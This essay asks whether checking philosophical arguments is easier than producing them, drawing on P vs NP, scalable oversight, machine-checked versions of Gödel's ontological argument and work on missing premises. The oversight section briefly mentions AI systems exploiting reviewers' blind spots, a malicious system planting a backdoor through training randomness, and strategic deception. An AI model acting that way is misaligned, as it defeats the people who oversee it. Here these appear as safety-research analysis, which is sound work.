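# Is checking a philosophical argument easier than producing one?

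## What does it mean for checking to be easier than producing?

The generator-verifier gap is the amount by which checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. For example, someone who wants the factors of 8,051 and knows no shortcut has to search, and if they try the prime numbers in order, twenty-two will fail before they reach 83, which divides evenly. Someone who is given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The size of the gap depends on the methods people know. A reader who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can write down (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) at once. Many plans for supervising capable AI systems assume that there is a gap for the work people will want from those systems, which may include philosophical argument.

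### P, NP and certificates

Computer scientists define this idea precisely. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm the answer quickly by a fixed procedure. For example, 83 is a certificate for the question "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 89?" *8.1 Oversight*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, uses Sudoku as an example. Filling the grid takes trial and error, while checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeats in the rows, columns and boxes. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that some problems with quickly checkable answers can't be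 solved quickly. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, has not been proved.

The same chapter infers that, if the conjecture is true, people might be able to delegate alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend) to AI systems, because checking the proposed solutions would be comparatively easy. The inference fails because P ≠ NP concerns how the number of steps grows, in the worst case, as inputs get longer without limit, whereas a single essay has a fixed length. Easy checking is also part of the definition of NP. A contributor to the discussion of Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) therefore concludes that the conjecture supports only the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". The conjecture does not settle whether a given task belongs in that group.

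Some well-defined problems probably have no quick way to check a proposed answer. Nobody knows a quick way to confirm a claim about how many assignments of true and false satisfy a long logical formula. In chess, generalised to boards of any size, checking whether a move is best is as hard as finding the best move, because the checker has to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. Arguments may be similar if a good one has to survive every possible series of objections and replies.

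Another contributor to the Wentworth discussion complains that people use the word "problem" both for formal puzzles and for choices such as which fridge to buy. Anyone can describe a slow method for counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, but nobody can describe any method, fast or slow, for answering "which fridge is best by my own long-term values?", so more computing power would not help. Deciding whether an essay makes a good argument about free will looks much more like choosing a fridge than like counting assignments.

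### Four gaps

People who say that checking is easier may mean that it takes less effort, is more reliable, requires less expertise, or still works when the producer is trying to win the checker's approval. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Effort is the easiest to measure. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022), who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, compares the time spent writing and reviewing an academic paper. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least a few months of full-time work, say over 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours in total.

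A check that takes little effort can still give the wrong verdict. Checking is more reliable than producing when people judge finished work correctly more often than they produce correct work. Leike cites an experiment in which separate NeurIPS committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject, and he regards the figure as very high given how little time reviewers spend. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong about whether a paper adds to knowledge. Leike allows for this, and claims only that evaluation is easier than production when the task is to write a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

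Consumers rely on the fact that judging a product often takes less expertise than making it. People who don't know how to make a pepper grinder can tell whether one grinds pepper. Leike gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. A buyer without laboratory equipment cannot measure what is in the pill, and low-quality products flood the market.

The gap between checking and producing is most fragile when work has been optimised to pass the check. If engineers train a system by rewarding whatever a reviewer accepts, training equally favours good work and work that exploits the reviewer's blind spots. In an online discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier essay by Leike, a critic treats this as the main problem with handing alignment research to AI systems. Leike concedes that inputs constructed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. One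 of his examples is a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a malicious system could plant in a new model by controlling the randomness used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would read the training code and approve it. A checker's record on honest mistakes is therefore little evidence of how well she would judge work selected to get past her.

The producer also has an advantage even when no one is being deceptive. A contributor to the Wentworth discussion observes that people who write something themselves can stay within the part of a subject they understand, whereas checkers have to deal with whatever they are given. Programmers sometimes find it easier to write their own code than to validate someone else's.

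### What there is to check in a philosophical argument

An argument has premises, which are the claims it starts from, and a conclusion. It is valid if its conclusion must be true when its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Here is a short one about free will:

1. Nobody is responsible for an act that she could not have avoided.
2. If the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, nobody could have avoided any act.
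3. Therefore, if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, nobody is responsible for any act.

In this case, the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions. To make certain, a logician can formalise the argument, which means restating it in a logical language with exact rules, and then run it through a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean or Isabelle that checks every step. Philosophers have already done this with some of their own arguments. This part of the work is the most like multiplying 83 by 97. The software can confirm only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so the user still has to decide whether to believe the assumptions.

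**Is everything stated?** Suppose the author goes on, "and so, if the past and the laws fix everything, punishment is always unjust". She needs a claim she hasn't stated, that punishing people who are not responsible is unjust. Logicians call this a suppressed premise, and an argument with one an enthymeme. To find it, the checker has to notice that a premise is missing.

**Do the words keep their meaning?** "Could not have avoided" may mean that the person would have done the same thing even if she had chosen otherwise. It may also mean that no other act was possible given exactly that past and those laws. Premise 1 is more plausible in the first sense, but premise 2 needs the second. An author who uses the expression in both senses equivocates, and her argument only seems valid. A proof assistant will not catch this if whoever formalised the argument used one symbol for both senses.

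**Are the premises true?** In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged premise 1 with a story about a man who does something entirely for his own reasons, unaware that someone else would have made him do it if he had wavered. The man could not have avoided the act, but he still seems responsible for it. Philosophers still disagree about what the story proves. A checker who doesn't know the story must come up with it or something as good, and coming up with such cases is a large part of producing philosophy.

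**Does the conclusion matter?** An argument can pass all the earlier tests and still only establish something that nobody doubted or that nothing else depends on. So the checker also has to judge which other questions the conclusion affects.

These tasks overlap in practice. Before anyone can formalise the argument and test it mechanically, they have to decide what its words mean and which missing premises to supply, and these judgements are harder than the test. The generator-verifier gap may therefore be wide for one task and absent for another, and a single verdict on "checking philosophy" would hide the difference.

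### Why AI oversight relies on the gap

Developers train current AI systems partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The method needs raters who can tell good outputs from bad. Leike (2023), in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, expects the method to start failing when systems take on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate, because people do not become able to judge harder tasks as AI improves.

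Scalable oversight covers methods that help people supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided. In Leike's example, a language model writes a whole code base, and a human reader would miss many of the bugs. A second model can point to a line and give an input that makes it fail, so the reader has only that claim to check. Recursive reward modelling repeats this kind of help. People first train assistants on tasks they can judge alone, then use those assistants to judge harder tasks, then train better assistants on the harder tasks. If evaluating is easier than producing, a person with an assistant has an advantage over an equally capable system that produces the work. Without that advantage, the procedure stalls. Debate, an oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, depends to some extent on the same assumption.

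Leike argues for the assumption mainly by giving examples. He begins with problems in NP, then turns to sport, where most spectators can see who is ahead but very few could play as well. Buyers compare smartphones that they could not build. Companies evaluate employees with far less effort than doing their jobs would take, and he says that if they could not, promotions and dismissals would be essentially random. He also cites the NeurIPS figures on academic research and extends the claim to alignment research. These examples are not equally strong evidence. Games that spectators cannot follow do not attract spectators, so professional sports have already been selected for being easy to evaluate. Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than establishing that some string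 of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

He adds that if he is wrong, and alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and each developer would have to solve it again from scratch. He thinks this would be bad news for human researchers too, whatever AI systems can do. This outcome is more plausible in philosophy, since philosophers have argued about free will for centuries and still disagree.

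Leike leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. He asks whether code is still easier to evaluate than to write if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it, and suspects that rewriting the code could be less work than checking it for hidden flaws. Most of his examples of evaluation being easier involve real-world feedback, such as a final score or a phone that someone can use. Nobody can test an argument about free will this way. In conceptual alignment research, the part of the field closest to philosophy, Leike reports that researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of work is real progress. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, stresses in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

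### The buyer who cannot check

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote his post to identify where he disagrees with Paul Christiano, an early proponent of scalable oversight. Wentworth believes that Christiano considers verification generally easy, and he thinks this view is badly wrong. He says that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen gives him a sore neck hours later, and tracing the pain to the screen takes some investigation. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers do not notice. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to miss flaws in the same way, because they do not know what to look for.

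Software strengthens the objection. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei gives websites as a clear case of easy checking, because a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anybody can quickly see whether it is working properly. A contributor to the Wentworth discussion imagines someone who hires a contractor to write part of an app and must verify that a large piece of code does what she wants and has no security holes. Some tools are supposed to prove both, but she must first express what she wants in a formal language. That can take as much work as writing the code, and she may not understand her own wishes well enough to do it. The products are similar, but Wei's user is checking something that can be seen by using the site, while the buyer needs to verify a property that use doesn't reveal, such as the absence of security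 holes.

Another participant replies that the whole post argues against the wrong claim. "Verification is easier than generation" is a comparison, so hidden faults in a fridge count against it only if building a better fridge would be easier than noticing the faults. This seems right, though incomplete, and people do gain enormously from using things they could not have made. Wentworth answers that for AI risk, a single property is enough to block delegation if survival depends on it and people find it hard to verify. He suggests strategic deception by the AI system as a possible example.

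The two sides are partly answering different questions. An overseer (the person or institution that must decide whether to rely on an AI system's work) can compare the difficulty of checking and producing to decide whether to delegate a task or do it herself. Once she has delegated it, she must decide whether to act on the result, and for that the checking must be good enough in absolute terms. She can ask for an explanation of work she does not understand. The problem is work she believes she understands but in which she has overlooked something.

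### Is philosophy a special case?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and a long-standing contributor to debates on AI safety, thinks that relying on AI systems is most precarious in philosophy. In the comments on his post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) worries that AI systems could corrupt people's values, deliberately or by accident. One remedy he considers promising is for an AI system to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. That would require progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. People understand the methods of mathematics and natural science well enough to have written down idealised versions of them: axiomatic set theory for mathematics, and for science Solomonoff induction, a formal rule for predicting from data that gives more weight to hypotheses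 a short computer program can express. Dai sees nothing comparable for philosophy. A checker of philosophical work therefore lacks an agreed account of what she is checking for. She may also never find out that an ethical theory she relied on was false, whereas engineers who rely on false physics soon do.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asks Dai why people could not work on metaphilosophy together with a cooperative AI system. Dai answers that metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, so if people have made little progress on it by the time they build such a system, the system probably will not help much. Shah sees no argument for this. He guesses that AI may even narrow the gap between technological and philosophical progress, since humans are only just capable of philosophical progress, but he calls his intuitions fragile and probably wrong. Neither of them has much evidence. One difficulty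 with Shah's proposal is that an overseer would need some understanding of what good philosophical reasoning is to judge the system's account of it. Dai later wrote, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, that he was not making much progress on the subject alone.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural science, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Mathematics also proceeds without experiments, yet mathematicians can judge each other's work. If Williamson is right, Dai has less reason to expect AI systems to fail at philosophy in particular. But philosophy may still be hard to check. Mathematicians can appeal to proofs and physicists to experiments, and anyone who claims that checking philosophy is easier than producing it still has to say what philosophers can appeal to when they disagree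 about a premise.

Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, replies more directly in *Can AI do philosophy?* He holds that people in general recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it. For example, it is easier to know that the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to match him. He adds that people already know some philosophical truths that no experiment confirms, such as that logical positivism is false. (The positivists held that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or can be tested empirically.) He proposes that philosophers grade AI systems until some systems surpass them, and that those systems then grade the next generation. He puts the odds at perhaps 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers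 to important moral questions.

The Parfit example is good evidence for a gap in expertise, but much weaker evidence that readers can tell whether Parfit was right. Bentham's Bulldog wants the graders to assess skill in reasoning and to ignore, as far as they can, whether they agree with the conclusions. He admits that the ideal Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever good they do, might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce. A grader could then correctly give both full marks for skill, even though their views contradict each other.

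## Can a philosophical argument come with a short proof that it is correct?

A certificate like the factor 83 can convince even someone who was sure that 8,051 was prime. A certificate for a philosophical claim would also have to convince a reader who doubts the claim. It would have to contain the premises, a derivation of the conclusion from them, and a fixed procedure for confirming that the premises are true.

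Proof assistants can check the derivation, as in mathematics. They also help reveal suppressed premises, because they reject a derivation that needs a claim nobody has entered. But they can't identify the claim the author had in mind, and they will accept any added premise that completes the derivation, including "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". The reader still has to judge whether the words keep the same meaning throughout, whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion matters. If someone derives a disputed premise from further premises, the reader has to assess those instead.

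### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument tries to establish that God exists from definitions and abstract principles, without any appeal to observation. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote one down in 1970, and another logician, Dana Scott, wrote out a slightly different version. Gödel's one undefined idea is that of a "positive" property, which is roughly a property that a perfect being would have. The computer scientists Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, list Scott's five axioms. In plain words, they are:

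1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like, which means having every positive property, is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The last axiom relies on two definitions. An essence of a thing is a property it has that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.

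The proof starts by showing that every positive property could belong to something. A property that nothing could have would necessarily imply every property, including its own negation. If it were positive, axiom 2 would make its negation positive too, which contradicts axiom 1. Since being God-like is positive, there could be a God-like being.

Next, suppose that a God-like being has some property. The property must be positive, because otherwise its negation would be positive and the being would have the negation instead. By axiom 4, the property is positive in every possible situation, so anything God-like in any possible situation has it. Being God-like is therefore an essence of any God-like being.

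By axiom 5, a God-like being also has necessary existence, so in any possible situation where there is one, there must be one. It follows that if there could be a God-like being, there must be one. This last step assumes that if one situation is possible from the standpoint of another, the second is also possible from the standpoint of the first.

### What the provers established

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the argument to automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs without help. *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* reports that the programs proved the final theorem from the intermediate results in a fraction of a second, but that none reached it directly from the axioms. A model finder called Nitpick also constructed a small imaginary world in which all of Scott's axioms hold, which shows that they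 don't contradict one another.

Gödel's own version failed this test. His definition of essence does not require a thing to have its essence. Nothing has the property of not being identical to itself, so that property trivially implies every other property, and under Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. If a thing had necessary existence, something would then have to be not identical to itself, so nothing could have necessary existence. But axiom 5 makes necessary existence positive, and the first step of the proof shows that something could have any given positive property, which is a contradiction.

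The prover Leo-II found this contradiction in 2013. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo write in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody had noticed it since the manuscript appeared in the early 1970s, although the argument was popular. They also say that understanding and verifying the machine's refutation took a long time, and that they had to reconstruct it in the proof assistant Isabelle. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) explain in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* that Leo-II found the crucial property by blind guessing. Like the factor 83, the property is hard to think of, but someone who has it can explain the contradiction in a paragraph.

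Scott's definition includes the requirement missing from Gödel's. Commentators believe Gödel left it out by mistake, and *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller 2026) notes that one of Gödel's earlier drafts had it.

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had objected that the axioms in Scott's version imply that everything true is necessarily true, which philosophers call modal collapse. The provers confirmed this. Suppose it is raining in Vienna. A God-like being then has the property of being such that it is raining in Vienna. The axioms imply that being God-like necessarily entails all of that being's properties, and that a God-like being necessarily exists, so it is necessarily raining in Vienna. Critics had also complained that Gödel needed a strong and contested logic of necessity, but the provers showed that a weaker logic is enough for the proof.

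Later work measures the gap between producing and checking derivations. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) rewrote the proofs for Lean and turned the steps of several versions of the argument into 294 theorems. Six automated provers together proved 232 of them within a minute. The other 62 are also provable, and Lean can check a proof of any of them once someone has written it.

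### What remained in dispute

Someone who accepts all these results can still reject the conclusion by rejecting an axiom. Axiom 1 is an obvious target, since it's not clear why either having brown hair or lacking it should be positive. The philosopher C. Anthony Anderson drops half of this axiom and holds only that a property and its negation are never both positive. He then revises the definitions of essence and being God-like to make the argument valid again. Computers have verified that his argument is valid and avoids modal collapse, but Kirchner and colleagues point out that it allows for several God-like beings.

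The logician Melvin Fitting thinks "positive property" is ambiguous. It could refer to a concept, such as honesty, or to the collection of individuals the concept applies to. If it refers to collections, the argument is still valid and modal collapse no longer follows. But honesty could then be positive only in an odd sense, in which no honest person could have failed to be honest. The provers can work out the consequences of each reading, but the choice between them depends on what Gödel meant and which notion of perfection is worth using.

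Isabelle has no built-in notion of necessity, so researchers make a further translation, from claims about what must be true into claims about what is true at every possible world. The language of possible worlds has terms for particular worlds, which the original logic lacks, so a proof that used one might be correct in Isabelle without being a proof in the original logic. Benzmüller checked the proofs of 427 facts for such terms and found none. His automatic test could not certify 114 of the proofs because the provers had introduced other, unnecessary terms, but each of those facts has another proof that passes.

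The step from one formal language to another is easier to check. When Benzmüller moved the argument from Isabelle to Lean, a program compared 548 pairs of statements and found that every pair matched. No program could compare Gödel's word "positive" with the symbol P in this way.

### Anselm's argument with one premise

The ontological argument goes back to Anselm, an eleventh-century archbishop. Rushby summarises it roughly as follows in *Computational Metaphysics*. If the greatest thing we can conceive did not exist in reality, something that did exist would be greater. So the greatest thing we can conceive must exist. Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo objected that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists.

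The philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reconstructed Anselm's argument with three premises, and in 2011 they reported that a program called Prover9 had derived the conclusion from just one of them. That premise is that if the greatest conceivable thing does not exist, something greater than it is conceivable. In their logic, nothing can be greater than "the greatest conceivable thing" unless some conceivable thing fits that description. So if the greatest conceivable thing did not exist, something conceivable would be greater than the greatest conceivable thing, which is a contradiction. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, described the discovery as one of the more interesting in its field, but called Anselm's premises "admittedly dubious".

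The simpler proof makes it easier to see what is wrong with the argument. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. If God exists, then "God does not exist" is false, so the premise is true. The premise and the conclusion therefore imply each other, and someone who doubts that God exists has just as much reason to doubt the premise. She might still accept the English version, because it sounds like a remark about greatness. The formal version also implies that there is a greatest conceivable thing, which used to be a separate premise.

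Paweł Garbacz criticised the simplification in *PROVER9's simplifications explained away* (2012). John Rushby, a computer scientist, later used a proof assistant to test several formalisations of Anselm's argument for question-begging premises. He found that every formalisation had such a premise by at least one of his three criteria. The same software can therefore help a critic, but she has to decide what counts as begging the question.

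### Refuting a claim with a counterexample

Refuting a general claim usually takes less than proving it, because a proof has to cover every case and a refutation needs only one counterexample. Odifreddi and Gomes recently claimed that modal collapse, where everything true is necessarily true, follows whenever the positive properties form an ultrafilter that God generates. An ultrafilter is a collection that contains exactly one of each property and its negation, along with the combination of any two of its members and everything that a member implies. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, refutes their claim with an example that fits in a few sentences. There are two possible worlds and a single individual who exists in both, and a property counts as positive at a world if the individual has it there. At each world the positive properties form an ultrafilter, and the individual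 is God-like. If it is raining at only one of the worlds, then "it is raining" is true there but not necessarily true, so modal collapse does not follow.

A reader can check this by hand, and the proof assistant Isabelle has checked it too. It does not quite end the dispute, because Odifreddi and Gomes may mean a single ultrafilter that is the same at every world. Benzmüller agrees that if they do, modal collapse follows for Gödel's notion of a positive property. He says the remaining disagreement is then whether this sameness should count as part of the ultrafilter structure.

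Counterexamples can also be hard to find. When axiom 3 was replaced with the weaker claim that any two positive properties combine into a positive property, automated provers couldn't derive the possibility of a God-like being, and Nitpick couldn't find a counterexample. Benzmüller explains that Nitpick searches only finite structures, while every counterexample here is infinite. He had to construct one from the natural numbers.

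The best-known counterexample in modern philosophy is to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier attacked this view in a three-page paper in 1963. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they both applied for, and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job himself, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers agree that it isn't knowledge.

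Readers can follow the story in a minute, but it depends on Gettier's stated assumptions that a person can be justified in believing something false and is also justified in believing what she deduces from it. Readers then have to judge for themselves whether Smith lacks knowledge, and no procedure can confirm their judgement. The story would not refute the definition for a reader who thought that Smith did know.

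Researchers have tested whether people share the judgement. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that most of the American students with a Western background denied knowledge in a similar story, while a small majority of those with an East Asian background attributed it. Later researchers failed to replicate the difference, and in 2017 Edouard Machery, Stich and others reported that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States all tended to deny knowledge in cases of this kind, so the early evidence of a cultural divide looks weak. The details of the story seem to matter, since Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman found in 2012 that ordinary readers often attribute knowledge in some cases with Gettier's structure.

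Even a judgement that everyone shares could be mistaken. Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that a simple and fruitful theory of knowledge may be worth keeping even if it conflicts with judgements about a few cases. Gettier's story is still about as close as philosophy comes to a short proof that an argument is correct. Frankfurt's story about the man who could not have acted otherwise has the same form, but philosophers agree less about it.

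### Formalising arguments automatically

Specialists have spent more than a decade formalising versions of Gödel's argument. Language models could greatly reduce the effort this kind of work takes. A model translates the premises and conclusion of an ordinary argument into logical formulas, and a program called a solver then looks for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. If the solver establishes that there is none, the formalised argument is valid. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, cite work by Lalwani and colleagues that uses this method to detect fallacies.

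The solver's guarantee applies only to the formulas, not to the original text. In some systems the model revises its formalisation in response to the solver's error messages. This helps when the model has made a slip. But if the original argument is bad, a model that keeps revising until the solver accepts the result may repair the argument by adding a premise or changing the sense of a word. The author would then get credit for an argument she never made.

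Bąba and Chudziak tested a more modest kind of check, on diagrams that show which claims in a text support or attack which others. They introduced faults, such as a missing entry or a circle of claims that support one another, into human-drawn diagrams of 112 short texts. A simple program catches all such faults by design. A language model caught at least 96 per cent of each kind in at least one of three attempts, but it also marked 11 of the 112 correct diagrams as faulty and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same diagram. The diagrams had ten nodes at most, so the results provide little evidence about checking a long philosophical paper. Bąba and Chudziak propose using exact programs wherever possible and leaving language models and, in the hardest cases, people to check that the diagram matches the text. They have not yet tested the part of their proposal that uses solvers.

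Pensatura is a more ambitious project by Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, two philosophers who moved into the technology industry. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) says the aim is "philosophy on demand" for people who have to make important decisions. The prototype coordinates AI systems that research a question, develop arguments and consider objections. For each argument, it records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim can have its own grounds and objections. The prototype also keeps rival interpretations of a source and distinguishes the argument its author gave from an improved version. It uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalised and includes a way to assess probabilities.

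A record like this could make checking easier, because a critic can object to a particular premise or support claim without reconstructing the whole argument. Lean can guarantee that the formalised parts are valid. But many philosophical arguments aim only to make their conclusions more plausible, and for these the reader has to judge the support claim herself. Calculating probabilities correctly doesn't help much if the initial estimates are poor. If each support claim needs further grounds, the record may also become too long for anyone to read. Clay says the project already uses about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and he expects this to grow to hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. He is asking philosophers to help work out what would make the philosophy produced by such systems successful.

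## How hard is it to find a premise the author left out?

Most arguments depend on something the author has not stated. *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, by the philosopher David Hitchcock, reports on samples of arguments from scholarly books and from calls to radio talk shows. The conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6 per cent of the scholarly arguments and 7.7 per cent of the spoken ones. Some of the others may have been meant only to show that their conclusions were probable, but anyone who wants a valid argument will usually have to add a premise.

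Adding a premise that makes an argument valid takes no skill, because "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion" works for any argument. In *Enthymematic Arguments*, Hitchcock (1985) uses the example "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia" to show how little this achieves. In standard logic the added premise is true because the conclusion is true, but the only way to establish it is to find out what the capital is. The completed argument therefore gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion.

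The checker needs a more general claim that she can test on other cases. Suppose someone argues, "He confessed to the crime, so he is guilty." She could replace "he" with "anyone", which gives "Anyone who confesses to a crime is guilty". According to *The Case of the Missing Premise*, this method appeals to people because it is mechanical. But the premise it gives here is false, since innocent people sometimes confess. The speaker may have been relying on a narrower claim, such as that people who confess freely and know details of the crime are guilty. Hitchcock recommends generalising as far as context and plausibility allow, so the checker must still judge what is plausible.

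### Rival criteria

In 1982 the philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished three kinds of unstated assumption. A gap-filler makes the conclusion follow from the stated premises, a back-up supports one of those premises, and a presupposition is needed for a premise to make sense. Burke's *Unstated Premises* (1985) illustrates the first two with the argument "This wine can't be Port. If it were, it would be sweet." The gap-filler is that the wine is not sweet, and the back-up is that Port is sweet. This gap-filler is easy to find because the stated premise already connects being Port with being sweet. Philosophical arguments often leave out that kind of connection, which makes the missing premise harder to find.

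Ennis also distinguished the assumptions an author uses from those her argument needs, so people who try to complete an argument may be looking for different things.

A reader could add the weakest premise that makes the argument valid, to avoid attributing more to the author than she needs. This always yields the uninformative premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", because, as Hitchcock points out, any premise that makes the argument valid must imply it.

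Another policy is to add the premise the author would accept. This is faithful to her, but she may be unavailable, or may not have had any premise in mind. Hitchcock, for example, once reasoned that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, and he was not aware of having left anything out.

A charitable reader looks for the most plausible premise that would make the conclusion follow. This gives the conclusion the most support, but may credit the author with a better argument than she made.

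Which missing premise a checker should look for depends on why she is checking. Hitchcock (2017) observes that people who interpret philosophical arguments add premises for different purposes. Some want to follow or strengthen the author's reasoning, while others want to support their own views or discredit the author's. An overseer deciding whether to believe a conclusion should look for the most plausible premise, but if she wants to know whether the author reasons well, she needs the premise the author used.

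Philosophers disagree about whether arguments have any unstated assumptions that are logically necessary. Ennis and Stephen Norris think there are none, and advised readers not to look for them. The LSAT and GRE, two American admissions tests, are based on the view that many arguments have such assumptions and that candidates can identify them. *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) defends criteria for doing so.

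### Epicurus on death

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is no harm to the one who dies. The best-known version of his argument is short:

1. While a person exists, her death has not come.
2. Once her death has come, she does not exist.
3. Therefore, her death is not bad for her.

"Death" here means being dead, since dying can obviously hurt. Premise 2 has a back-up, because Epicurus believed that the soul is made of atoms that scatter when a person dies. Readers who expect an afterlife will object at that point. Everyone else can accept both premises and still ask why the conclusion follows, since the premises don't mention what is good or bad for anyone. At least three claims would fill the gap:

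- The bare conditional: if a person never exists at the same time as her death, her death is not bad for her.
- The experience premise: nothing is bad for a person unless she experiences it.
- The existence premise: nothing is bad for a person unless she exists at the same time as it.

The experience premise also needs the truism that nobody experiences anything while she does not exist.

The bare conditional is the weakest of the three premises, and it doesn't help the checker assess the argument. Someone who thinks death is bad because it deprives people of future years has no reason to accept the conditional.

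Epicurus would choose the experience premise. In his *Letter to Menoeceus* he says that everything good and bad lies in sensation, although people who quote the short version of his argument usually leave this out. In 1970 the philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a problem for this premise. Suppose a man's friends betray and ridicule him behind his back, and he never finds out. If this is bad for him, as many readers think, the experience premise is false and the argument is unsound.

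Nagel's story does not affect the existence premise, because the man is alive while his friends betray him. A critic needs a case in which the person no longer exists, such as one where someone burns a novelist's last manuscript the day after she dies. But this is much less clearly bad for the novelist than the betrayal is for the man. The critic can also argue that death is bad for a person because of the years she loses. A follower of Epicurus will then ask when the loss is bad for her, since she has lost nothing before she dies and does not exist afterwards. Philosophers still disagree about how to answer, so a careful checker would call the argument unrefuted but disputed.

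Another, safer premise is that nothing feels bad to a person who does not exist. Almost everyone accepts this, but it shows only that being dead does not feel bad. The argument would then be sound, but few people who fear losing their future would deny its conclusion.

The verdict therefore depends on which premise the checker finds. If she thinks only of the experience premise, she may use Nagel's story to refute it and believe she has dealt with the argument. To see that she has not, she has to think of the existence premise and then a new kind of counterexample, which is the same work a philosopher does when writing about death.

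### The Tortoise's objection

It might seem that an author could prevent these problems by listing everything she assumes. Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, described an obstacle in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). Achilles presents an argument about a triangle:

1. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
2. The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
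3. Therefore, the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises 1 and 2 but asks why he must accept the conclusion, 3. Achilles gets him to accept another premise, that if 1 and 2 are true, 3 must be true. The Tortoise writes it down and asks why he must accept the conclusion now. Achilles then needs a further premise, that if all three premises are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise can ask the same question about each longer argument, and they are still adding premises months later.

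The usual lesson is that a person who draws a conclusion has to follow a rule of inference, and that adding the rule to the premises does not replace following it, because using the new premise would require another rule, and so on. Proof assistants avoid this regress because their designers build the rules into the software. There are only a few of these rules, and mathematicians know what they are.

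Outside logic and mathematics, people may follow rules that nobody has written down. Hitchcock argues that the assumption behind an incomplete argument is better understood as a rule of this kind than as a missing premise. This would explain why he was not aware of leaving out a premise about houses near main roads. Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, similarly argues that "All men are mortal" does not fill a gap in "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal". He thinks it supports the speaker's implicit claim that if the premise is true, so is the conclusion.

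If a follower of Epicurus calls the existence premise a rule of inference, the checker still has to assess the same general claim, and the burned manuscript is just as relevant to whether anyone should follow the rule. But an author can list every premise she knows of and still rely on a bad rule that isn't on the list. Formalising the argument can help expose such a rule.

### How well people find missing premises

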